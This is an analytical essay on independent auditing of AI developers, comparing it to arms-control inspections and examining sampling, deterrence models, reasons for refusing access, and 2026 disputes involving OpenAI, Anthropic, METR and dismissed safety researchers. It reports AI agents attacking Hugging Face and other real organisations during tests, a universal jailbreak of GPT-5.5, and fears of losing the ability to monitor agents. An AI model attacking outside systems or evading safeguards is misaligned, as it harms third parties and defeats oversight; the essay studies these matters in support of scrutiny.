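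The other eight were Type Two inspections, which covered non-deployed weapons. Inspectors used them to check the other side's declared stocks and to confirm that it had converted or eliminated weapons as reported. They could also return to a site that had been removed from the list, to check that nobody was using it for a forbidden purpose.

START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, of four types, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START allowed only 18, which worried some observers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation answered that START I covered 70 sites and New START only 35, and quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, then the senior US military officer, as saying there would be "almost twice as many inspections per facility". That is wrong if every inspection counts as one, because the yearly number per site rose from 0.40 to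 0.51, an increase of less than 30%. The claim holds only if each Type One inspection counts as two, because it covered what had taken two visits under START I. Both ways of counting are defensible. AI audits will be hard to compare for the same reason, since a "visit" could mean an afternoon of interviews or six weeks of searching logs.

Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START negotiations, told the Senate that inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies (*Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). But inspectors could visit only declared and formerly declared sites. Each side monitored everything else with satellites and similar means, which the treaty forbade the other to obstruct. An AI auditor who can examine only the models a developer has declared has no equally good way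 to look for undeclared ones.

Each side also inspected the other, so a government that obstructed visits could expect the same in return. Even so, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. AI developers don't inspect their auditors, so they lack this reason to cooperate.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a visit on demand

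Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to industrial sites that governments have declared. Most declared sites are eligible, according to *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) from the UK's energy department, DESNZ. The convention also allows challenge inspections, which can cover undeclared sites. The treaty text, published by the OPCW, lets any member state request an inspection of any location in another member state to resolve a suspected violation, but the requesting state must explain its suspicion. The OPCW's director-general chooses the inspectors, who can't be nationals of either country.

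The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry. The 41-member Executive Council can block the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of all its members (31) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Without 31 votes to block it, the inspection goes ahead. This default matters more than the size of the majority, because if approval took 31 votes, the accused state's allies could stop almost any inspection. The Council can also consider making a state that abuses the right to request inspections pay some of the cost, which discourages harassment.

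The host still has several ways to slow things down. Under the convention's verification rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the timetable for a disputed undeclared site runs as follows:

1. Within 24 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must propose another perimeter if it can't accept the one requested. The new perimeter must include the whole of the original.
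2. Within 36 hours of arrival, it must bring the team to the site.
3. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on a perimeter. If they fail, the host's version stands.
4. Within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must give access inside the perimeter originally requested.

With the 12 hours' notice, a host can have five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in. The rules partly compensate for this delay. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can watch the exits and take samples of air, soil and waste water, but they can't search people or the private cars people leave in.

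Five days would be far too long to wait to inspect an AI developer's records. Traces of a chemical may survive a hurried clean-up, but someone with the right permissions can delete a log in seconds without removing anything from the site. An AI version of this procedure would need either much shorter deadlines or a freeze on deletion from the moment the request arrived.

The convention uses managed access, under which the host may shield sensitive items unrelated to chemical weapons during an inspection. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit the analysis of a sample to whether certain listed chemicals are present, or let inspectors enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose at random. If a violation were hidden in one of 20 buildings and inspectors could enter five, they would have a 25% chance of choosing that building.

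A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to offer another way of resolving the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It can't invoke secrecy to hide a violation. The inspectors' final report, which goes to every member state, must assess how much access and cooperation they received. This assessment is close to what AI auditors call disclosure of limits, except that the inspectors have to include it.

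The duty to offer an alternative would be worth adding to AI audits. The reported terms don't require OpenAI to answer Apollo's question another way when it withholds material. Under managed access, a developer that refused to show a set of training logs might have to let the auditor's program search them for one kind of event and return only a count. The count would reveal little about how the company trains its models, but it could show whether the event occurred.

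Governments have accused one another of breaking the convention, but none is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, so it is unclear how well the procedure would work against a host with something to hide.

### Passive quotas

When many parties have a right to inspect, the host needs some protection from all of them arriving at once. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and similar weapons. The treaty protected hosts through passive quotas. A state's passive quota is the number of inspections it must accept in a given period, and its active quota is the number it may carry out.

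The number of declared inspections a state had to accept depended on how many of its units and sites held weapons covered by the treaty, so a country with larger forces had to accept more. The quota also changed over time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*. It was higher for the first 120 days, when states needed to check one another's opening declarations. It fell during the three years in which they destroyed surplus weapons, rose again for 120 days so that they could check the result, and then settled at an intermediate level. Visits to watch the destruction of weapons didn't count against any quota.

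A state had to accept inspections of its declared sites within the quota. Challenge inspections elsewhere on its territory had a separate quota, and the state could refuse them.

| Scheme | Who can start a visit | Where inspectors can go | Limit on visits | Can the host refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assessments in 2026 | The developer, by invitation | Wherever the developer agrees | Set by the developer | Yes |
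| Resident bank examiners | The supervisor | Throughout the bank | None; presence is continuous | No |
| New START | Either country | Declared and formerly declared sites | 18 a year | No |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | Any location in another member state | No annual quota | No, but it may shield unrelated secrets |
| Conventional forces, declared site | Any member state | Declared units and sites | Passive quota | No |
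| Conventional forces, challenge inspection | Any member state | Other specified areas | Separate passive quota | Yes |

A passive quota, which caps the weeks of visits a developer must accept each year, could limit the burden on its staff. If eight outside groups each had a right to four weeks a year at OpenAI, the company would have visitors for 32 weeks and might reasonably object. A cap of 16 weeks would let it plan. But the company could invite its favourite auditors in January and tell everyone else that the quota was full. To prevent this, visits at the developer's invitation shouldn't count towards the cap, and someone other than the developer should allocate the weeks. Visits after serious incidents shouldn't count either, or a developer that had used up its quota by October could refuse visits after an incident in November.

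### How many records to read

An auditor who has been given access usually has to sample the developer's records. Suppose that 1% of them would each disprove something the company has claimed. If the auditor picks *n* records at random, the chance of missing all the disproving ones is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So an auditor who reads 299 records has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

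That number barely changes once there are many records, whether 100,000 or 100 million, so even a small team can detect a common fault at a very large company. With only 1,000 records, ten of them bad, the auditor would need to read 258.

Rare faults are much harder to find. If 0.1% of the records are bad, the auditor must read 2,995 for a 95% chance of finding one. If a set of a million records contains just one bad record, the same chance requires reading 950,000. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad record they read. An auditor who misses half of them would need to read 598 records if 1% were bad.

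Bad records may cluster. Suppose they make up 1% of the total and all date from three days out of 300, when a monitor was switched off. An auditor who draws 299 records at random from the whole period has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an auditor who picks a single day at random and reads 299 records from it has only a 1% chance of picking a bad day. An auditor on a short visit should therefore ask for records from the whole year and choose them without the developer's help.

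### When inspections deter cheating

An inspection can also prevent cheating by making it too risky. In the simplest model, a developer that keeps its commitments gets 0. If it cheats and nobody inspects, it gains *g*. If it cheats and the auditor inspects, the auditor always finds out, and the developer ends up *b* worse off than if it had complied. With an inspection probability of *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pb*. Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means

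*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *b*).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the auditor has to inspect only 10% of the time.

Now let the developer refuse. A developer that has cheated will turn the auditor away if refusing leaves it only *r* worse off than complying would have, where *r* is smaller than *b*. The loss from being caught then drops out of the calculation, and the condition becomes

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *r*).

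If *r*, the developer's loss from refusing a visit, is 5, the required probability of a visit rises from 10% to 67%. Over a working year of 50 weeks, with a separate opportunity to cheat each week, the auditor would need to make surprise visits in about 34 weeks instead of five. At that frequency, it might be just as practical to keep an auditor on site permanently. Raising the penalty for being caught from 90 to 900 wouldn't help, because the developer would refuse the visit and avoid the penalty. Raising *r* to 30 would reduce the required probability to 25%.

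Even these figures are favorable to the auditor, because they are calculated as if a developer that refuses access also loses whatever it gained by cheating. That might be true if refusal halted the relevant training run. But if the developer keeps its gain of 10 and loses only 5 from bad publicity, it comes out 5 ahead even when an auditor turns up every time, so no number of visits would deter it.

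Outsiders may also learn little from a refusal. A visit burdens honest developers too, by taking up staff time and exposing secrets. If that burden exceeds 5, an honest developer will also refuse, and outsiders can't tell it from a cheating one. Managed access helps because it reduces the burden on honest developers, which makes a refusal more suspicious.

Real auditors also miss things. If the auditor detects cheating only half the time and the developer can't refuse, the required probability of inspection doubles to 20%. With these numbers, a cheating developer does better to admit an auditor than to refuse if the auditor's chance of catching it is below 15%. If that chance is below 10%, even constant inspection won't deter cheating. A developer that readily admits an auditor may therefore have nothing to hide, or it may be cheating and not expect to be caught.

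*Inspection Games* (2002), by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, surveys the literature to which the model belongs. The results in that literature depend partly on whether the inspector can commit to a plan. If visits are expensive and the inspector can't commit, it has little reason to keep inspecting a host that always complies, and once it stops, the host has a reason to cheat. Some cheating therefore occurs in equilibrium. If the inspector can announce a high enough rate of inspection and is bound to keep to it, the host does best by complying. A treaty or contract that fixes the number of visits but lets the auditor choose the dates can provide that commitment, whereas an auditor that needs a new invitation for each visit can't commit.

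These games can also include false alarms, where an inspector accuses a host that has complied. An AI auditor who treats every strange log entry as evidence of misconduct will catch more cheats, but will also accuse more honest companies and give them a better reason to refuse access.

Nobody has measured *g*, *b* or *r* for an AI developer, so 67% isn't an estimate of how often METR should visit OpenAI. The model also assumes that the developer knows it is cheating and weighs the consequences. OpenAI didn't decide to have its agents attack Hugging Face, so the threat of inspection couldn't have deterred the company from doing so, although it might have encouraged better supervision of the agents. To find faults that the developer doesn't know about, an auditor needs enough time and access, and the sampling figures are a better guide than the deterrence figures.

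## Why and how developers refuse or withdraw access

A developer can have good reasons to refuse an auditor access, but a dishonest developer can give the same reasons. To judge a refusal, outsiders need to know what harm the access could do and whether a less restrictive measure would prevent it.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote the most detailed work on the security risks, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. They consulted 39 experts, including auditors and staff of AI developers, and Google supported the project. They identify seven risks. An outsider might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or find ways past its safeguards. Someone might also expose secrets by accident, steal an auditor's login, or keep using access that should have ended.

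They then rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table gives some of their ratings, which they describe as indicative.

| Access | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
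| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Overall, Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the riskiest kind of access. A developer can therefore cite their ratings as a reason not to let an auditor retrain a model. Because they studied tests of models, their ratings don't cover incident files, staff interviews or internal messages, so a developer can't use the ratings to justify withholding those.

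### Theft of the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, and the developer can't get it back. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Even without the weights, someone who can send a model enough queries can train another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to its models.

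The main safeguard is to have the auditor work on the developer's computers. Hurel and colleagues recommend systems that block file exports, security screening, session logs and logins that expire automatically. They also suggest secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that can run an auditor's program without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably.

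LLaMA leaked after Meta had let copies leave its control. The leak is a good argument against sending auditors a model's weights, but a weak one against letting them work under supervision on the developer's hardware. Supervised access still carries some risk, because an attacker could steal an auditor's login. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. A small non-profit with access to several AI developers would be a similar target. A stolen password is much less useful if the non-profit's staff can log in only from devices that stay in the developer's building, although a dishonest auditor could still photograph a screen.

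### Trade secrets reaching a rival

Developers have more reason to worry about what auditors remember. An auditor who learns that an expensive training method works will still know it when reviewing a rival, and no log will record a hint given in conversation. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies could pass on this kind of knowledge without meaning to. Technical access can also reveal more than the developer intends. For instance, an auditor who sees the probabilities a model gives to possible next words may be able to work out details of its size and architecture.

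Developers can vet auditors, show them only what they need, and forbid them to work for a rival at the same time or for a period afterwards. Because the field is small, these measures limit how many audits can be done. If an auditor spent four months at OpenAI and then had to wait six months before auditing Anthropic, they could examine only about one company a year. An auditing group could assign different people to different developers, but only if it had enough specialists.

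Even with these measures, a developer can't rule out leaks. But it accepts a larger risk from its own employees, who know more than any auditor and can leave for a rival. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. Auditors add to that risk, but probably not by much if they are few and the developer has vetted them. The risk is a better reason to withhold a few especially valuable methods than to keep auditors out.

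### Customer data and legal privilege

Customers tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in unpublished financial accounts. They agreed to let the developer process this material, but may reasonably object to an auditor reading it. A contract or data-protection law may also forbid the developer from sharing it.

To protect customers' privacy, the developer can remove names, use only the conversations of customers who consent, or run the auditor's search itself and return a count. None of these methods is perfect. A conversation can identify its author without naming them, and heavy editing can remove the evidence. For example, if an agent attacked a hospital's network, an auditor might not understand the attack from a log with every detail of the network removed. Customer privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold records of agents working for the developer's own staff, because most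 of those records should contain little or no customer data.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows one to an outsider usually loses the protection, so people suing the company can demand it. Documents prepared for a lawsuit have stronger protection. A company loses it mainly by disclosing them to an opponent or in a way likely to let an opponent get them. A company lawyer who won't show METR a memo about the Hugging Face attack may therefore be taking an ordinary legal precaution.

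But privilege doesn't cover the facts themselves. OpenAI can withhold what an engineer told its lawyers about the attack while still giving an auditor the server logs and letting the engineer describe what happened. If lawyers run the whole investigation, however, the only complete account of the incident may be privileged. A developer could reduce this problem by having engineers write a factual timeline after every serious incident, as a routine record that auditors may read.

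### Dangerous knowledge

An auditor testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon may need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. A malicious auditor could use that version to cause harm, and Charnock and colleagues give the example of planning a cyberattack. Even a careful auditor will learn which questions get past the filters, and that information would be useful to an attacker.

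Hurel and colleagues recommend giving auditors different levels of access depending on their security clearance, limiting how long they can attack a model's safeguards, and running fine-tuning experiments in an isolated environment. Auditors would have to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours. These measures are sensible, but someone still has to store the test results, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing them as high. An auditor's detailed record of every successful attack would be dangerous if it leaked.

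A hacking test can also harm outsiders while it runs, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. A developer may therefore have good reason to stop a test even if it fully trusts the auditor.

### Staff time and release dates

Auditors often need answers from the safety researchers the developer can least spare. These researchers may also have to prepare a special version of the model, set up secure accounts, escort visitors and explain the code. A long audit before release can also delay a product while rivals launch theirs.

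Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to manage the auditor's requests and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Developers can also give auditors early checkpoints so that testing can start before the model is finished. Some testing must still wait for the finished model, because late training can change how a model behaves.

A release date is a weak reason for a short audit, since the developer chose the date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports on a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. They cited The New York Times for the claim that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship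 on time. If that account is right, release pressure was weakening internal checks too, and an outside auditor would have been even easier to hurry.

### Legal exposure

If an auditor writes that a developer's monitors miss dangerous agents, and one of those agents later causes damage, the victim's lawyers will want to quote the report as proof that the developer knew. A developer that never invited an auditor would have no such report. The audited developer can therefore argue that it is unfair for openness to create more legal risk than secrecy.

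Hurel and colleagues list liability waivers and "safe harbour" terms for good-faith research, under which a developer might promise not to sue an auditor who follows the rules. But these terms don't protect the developer from anyone else. Only a change in the law could stop courts or regulators from using an auditor's findings against the developer, and such a change might also deprive victims of evidence they need. A developer can reduce its legal risk by quickly fixing the problems an auditor finds and documenting the fixes, although this doesn't remove its liability for earlier harm.

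Avoiding legal liability is the worst ground for refusing access, because the findings most likely to create legal trouble are often those the public most needs. Developers also have little reason to admit to it. Outsiders should therefore scrutinize privacy and trade-secret claims more closely when the developer is already being sued, though those claims may still be true.

All the technical measures that Hurel and colleagues recommend are the developer's responsibility, while the developer and auditor share responsibility for most of the procedures and contracts. A developer's first refusal on security grounds is therefore easier to accept than its third, because by then it has had time to build the secure system it said it lacked.

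### From narrow scope to refusal

A developer rarely has to refuse an audit outright. The mildest restriction is to agree to a narrower question than the auditor wanted, as with METR's assessment of a single OpenAI training run. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called its scope "extremely narrow" in a comment that thezvi quotes. The assessment may still be a good one of that run, so this kind of restriction is hard to criticise unless the auditor publishes its original request.

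Short testing windows have been a more common complaint. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, for both its own staff and outside groups. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Because the cuts reportedly affected its own staff too, they are better evidence of haste than of an attempt to keep outsiders from finding something. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, which suggests that OpenAI was not the only developer working to such deadlines.

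Developers may also give an auditor access only after they release a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of new models before release, but the commitment was voluntary and the UK institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) could not enforce it. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading companies still had not given the institute such access. It could test models that were already public, but too late to influence the decision to release them. Access improved later that year, when the UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

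Approved staff lists, such as the one for Apollo at OpenAI, limit whom an auditor can speak to even after it has been let into the company. According to thezvi, Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said, and explain how that limited its conclusions. But this doesn't help if the employee who knew about a problem was not on the list and never spoke to Apollo.

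Developers sometimes interrupt outside work that has already begun. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, which test how well its models can attack computer systems. A week later, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Whether these events justified interrupting outside work depends on details discussed below.

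Non-renewal, where the developer lets an agreement end, is easy to disguise because nobody has to give a reason for not signing another contract. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October feared that it would stop working with METR, but OpenAI announced new work with METR on 16 November. METR's second assessment still had no agreed scope, so OpenAI could let that part of the relationship lapse without formally ending anything.

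Outright refusal is the most severe restriction on access, but it may leave the least public evidence. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some major AI companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. The absence of an audit doesn't prove that the developer refused one, though. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026) and can't examine every model that developers invite it to test. Auditors could make the record clearer by publishing their access requests, with the date of each and the reply.

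### Telling a safety pause from a withdrawal

A developer that stops a dangerous test may be protecting the public, but it may also welcome an excuse to send the auditor away. It could give the same explanation in both cases, so what it does next is better evidence of its motive than its stated reason.

| Evidence | More likely in a safety pause | More likely in a withdrawal to avoid scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
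| Who stops work | The developer's own teams and outsiders | Only outsiders |
| What stops | Tests or tools that could cause harm | Interviews and reading of old records as well |
| What happened beforehand | A technical failure that others can verify | An awkward request or a damaging draft finding |
| What happens to the records | The developer preserves them for the auditor | The developer withholds or deletes them |
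| How work resumes | Under stated conditions, with outsiders returning when insiders do | Without a timetable, or with narrower access for outsiders |

No single item in the table is conclusive. A real failure may happen in the same week as a damaging draft, and secure access for outsiders may take longer to restore than access for staff. The best evidence would be a dated record of who lost access to what and when they got it back.

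Anthropic's halt in July responded to a genuine hazard, since its models had attacked real organisations during tests. Anthropic wrote in a 31 August post that it had also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Restricting its own work in this way supports the safety explanation. To rule out the other explanation, an outsider would want to know when external evaluators could resume and whether Anthropic's own staff had resumed similar tests earlier.

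It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause ended any outside auditor's access. Read literally, a pause on evaluation and tool use would stop outsiders from testing how the most capable models behave as agents, but not from reading old logs or interviewing staff. Few auditors may have had access to lose, because METR and Redwood had published their findings on the Hugging Face attack in August and the four embedded pilots had not yet begun.

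Constantin reports that the House Democrats want OpenAI to keep the pause in place until independent oversight exists. But the pause could block the overseers' own tests, which they would probably want to run on the same models before normal work resumes. OpenAI could solve this by making an exception for supervised tests in a secure environment. Offering one would be good evidence that the company was not using the pause to avoid scrutiny.

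### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A developer can also make an auditor's access less useful by removing or frightening the employees who help the auditor. Critics accused OpenAI of this after it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

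The Journal's sources said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not publicly said what the information was, and it denies firing them for raising safety concerns.

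Korbak and Balesni both link their dismissals to outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

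Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They therefore accept that he shared some material, and the disagreement may be partly about whether it was still confidential after he removed those details.

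Wang says OpenAI told her that it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove that access when she asked. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, she told the executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message. The reason she reports has no obvious connection with auditors, although she too warned that employees who work closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

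On 8 October, the three published their letter to members of OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and denied being the source of an article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts.

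OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to their statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also said that OpenAI would be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and was completing contracts with outside assessors. An internal memo had already said that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. This agreement doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, since it would have had good reason to endorse the recommendations publicly whatever its reason for the dismissals.

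A more specific account emerged later in October. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, though someone leaking secrets might use them to hide the evidence. If the messages are gone, the researchers will have a harder time proving that they shared nothing confidential. Using the setting may have broken a company record-keeping rule, but that would not establish what they discussed.

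OpenAI hasn't publicly said what information the researchers shared, who received it, which rule each of them broke, or whether a manager had approved the contact. These details would help settle the dispute, as would knowing whether the company would have punished someone who did the same things without criticising its safety work. METR declined to comment to NPR. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

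OpenAI has some reason to stay silent, since employers often keep such matters private and the details might be confidential. But its silence leaves remaining staff unsure what they may say. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to him and to outside groups. An engineer with that fear may avoid an auditor even if OpenAI has approved their conversation.

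The researchers asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. thezvi called this an important early test of OpenAI's intentions. The November pilots partly answered this request, but under Apollo's terms OpenAI still learns when an unlisted employee wants to talk. A separate, protected channel for reporting problems to auditors would help more.

METR lost its main technical contact at OpenAI five weeks after publishing its report on the attack, but the available evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers to obstruct outside scrutiny. OpenAI could let an independent reviewer compare the messages with its rules and its treatment of similar cases, without making any of them public. Until someone makes that comparison, neither OpenAI's account nor the researchers' deserves full confidence.

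## The bargaining power of developer and auditor

OpenAI had dismissed METR's main technical contact by the start of October, yet in November METR agreed to new work there on a narrower subject than it had proposed. An auditor can protest, but it usually loses more than the developer if talks break down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, goes further, saying in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

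### What each side loses if talks fail

A developer that can't agree with one auditor can hire another. On 18 September, while it was still talking to METR, Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive on both sides. Anthropic could therefore keep negotiating with other auditors without depending on any of them.

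The developer can also rely on its own tests. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that red-teaming it had commissioned confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

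A delay in the audit does the developer little harm, because it can release a model without the auditor's agreement. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. If a release required a finished audit, delay would hurt the developer as well, and auditors who asked for more time would have some chance of getting it.

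An auditor that loses access to a frontier developer can't easily replace it, because there are only a few such developers and nobody else can show the auditor their unreleased models. The auditor also loses influence, since a group that knows a company's systems can get a fault fixed before the public hears of it. A commercial auditor may also lose income, a worry that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

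What an auditor can demand depends on the developer's alternatives. Suppose an audit by METR is worth 10 to a developer, and an audit by a more accommodating firm is worth 8 but requires access that costs the developer 1. The second firm offers a net benefit of 7, so the developer will meet METR's demands only if they cost less than 3. If customers and governments trusted the second firm's audit so little that it was worth only 2 to the developer, the developer would accept demands from METR that cost less than 9. An auditor can therefore gain bargaining power by persuading people not to trust weak audits, even if its own audits don't improve.

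Kokotajlo's "all" is an exaggeration, because good auditors are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and far fewer could investigate something like the Hugging Face attack. An auditor also gains some power once it has access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood told OpenAI about gaps in its data on the attack, and received a more complete set of transcripts on their third and last visit. OpenAI presumably didn't want them to report that its transcripts were incomplete.

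### What makes refusal costly

A public promise makes refusal more embarrassing, and researchers dismissed by OpenAI have used Altman's pledge to put this pressure on the company. The pledge has not yet given any auditor employee-like access at OpenAI, which has justified its pilots by citing the weaker White House Accord instead. In the passage ITPro quotes, OpenAI says only that the pilots support its commitments under the Accord, though ITPro interprets this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act.

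Staff who leave or speak out can make it harder for a developer to refuse or withdraw audit access. Amodei made his pledge after researchers left Anthropic and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors the day after the three dismissed researchers published their letter. The timing suggests that both companies wanted to reassure their staff, although OpenAI must have been discussing the contracts for some time before the letter. Dismissals weaken this pressure because they give the remaining employees more reason to keep quiet.

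Investors could have a large effect on how much access developers give auditors. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that Anthropic has filed its prospectus for a share sale. People buying shares may want evidence that a serious accident won't destroy the company, but they also want it to keep its methods from rivals. Customers might prefer an audited model, or just a cheaper one. There is little public evidence so far that either group has made a developer give auditors more access.

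Insurers have put pressure on other industries. After a steam boiler killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection system. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that insurers could offer AI developers lower premiums for credible outside assessments. It concedes that this is harder for AI, because one failure could cause losses around the world, and that insurers would need strong liability laws first. An article in Fortune (2026) also expects insurers to enter the market for AI verification "eventually".

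The threat of regulation has had more visible results. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have independent organisations check developers' safety practices. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, met one of them to support that part of the bill. Anthropic backed two related California bills in August, but OpenAI formally endorsed them only on the day Governor Newsom signed them, too late to affect whether they passed. President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which makes a federal requirement look less likely. A developer may offer voluntary audits as a reason not to pass a law, so the threat of regulation can lead to an audit that looks good without revealing much.

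### Whether Anthropic's terms moved OpenAI's

Anthropic's pledge clearly prompted OpenAI's, since Altman answered it within the day. It is less clear whether the terms Anthropic later gave METR influenced the terms OpenAI offered its own assessors.

OpenAI's publication terms improved during 2026. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. Under terms Apollo accepted in November, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

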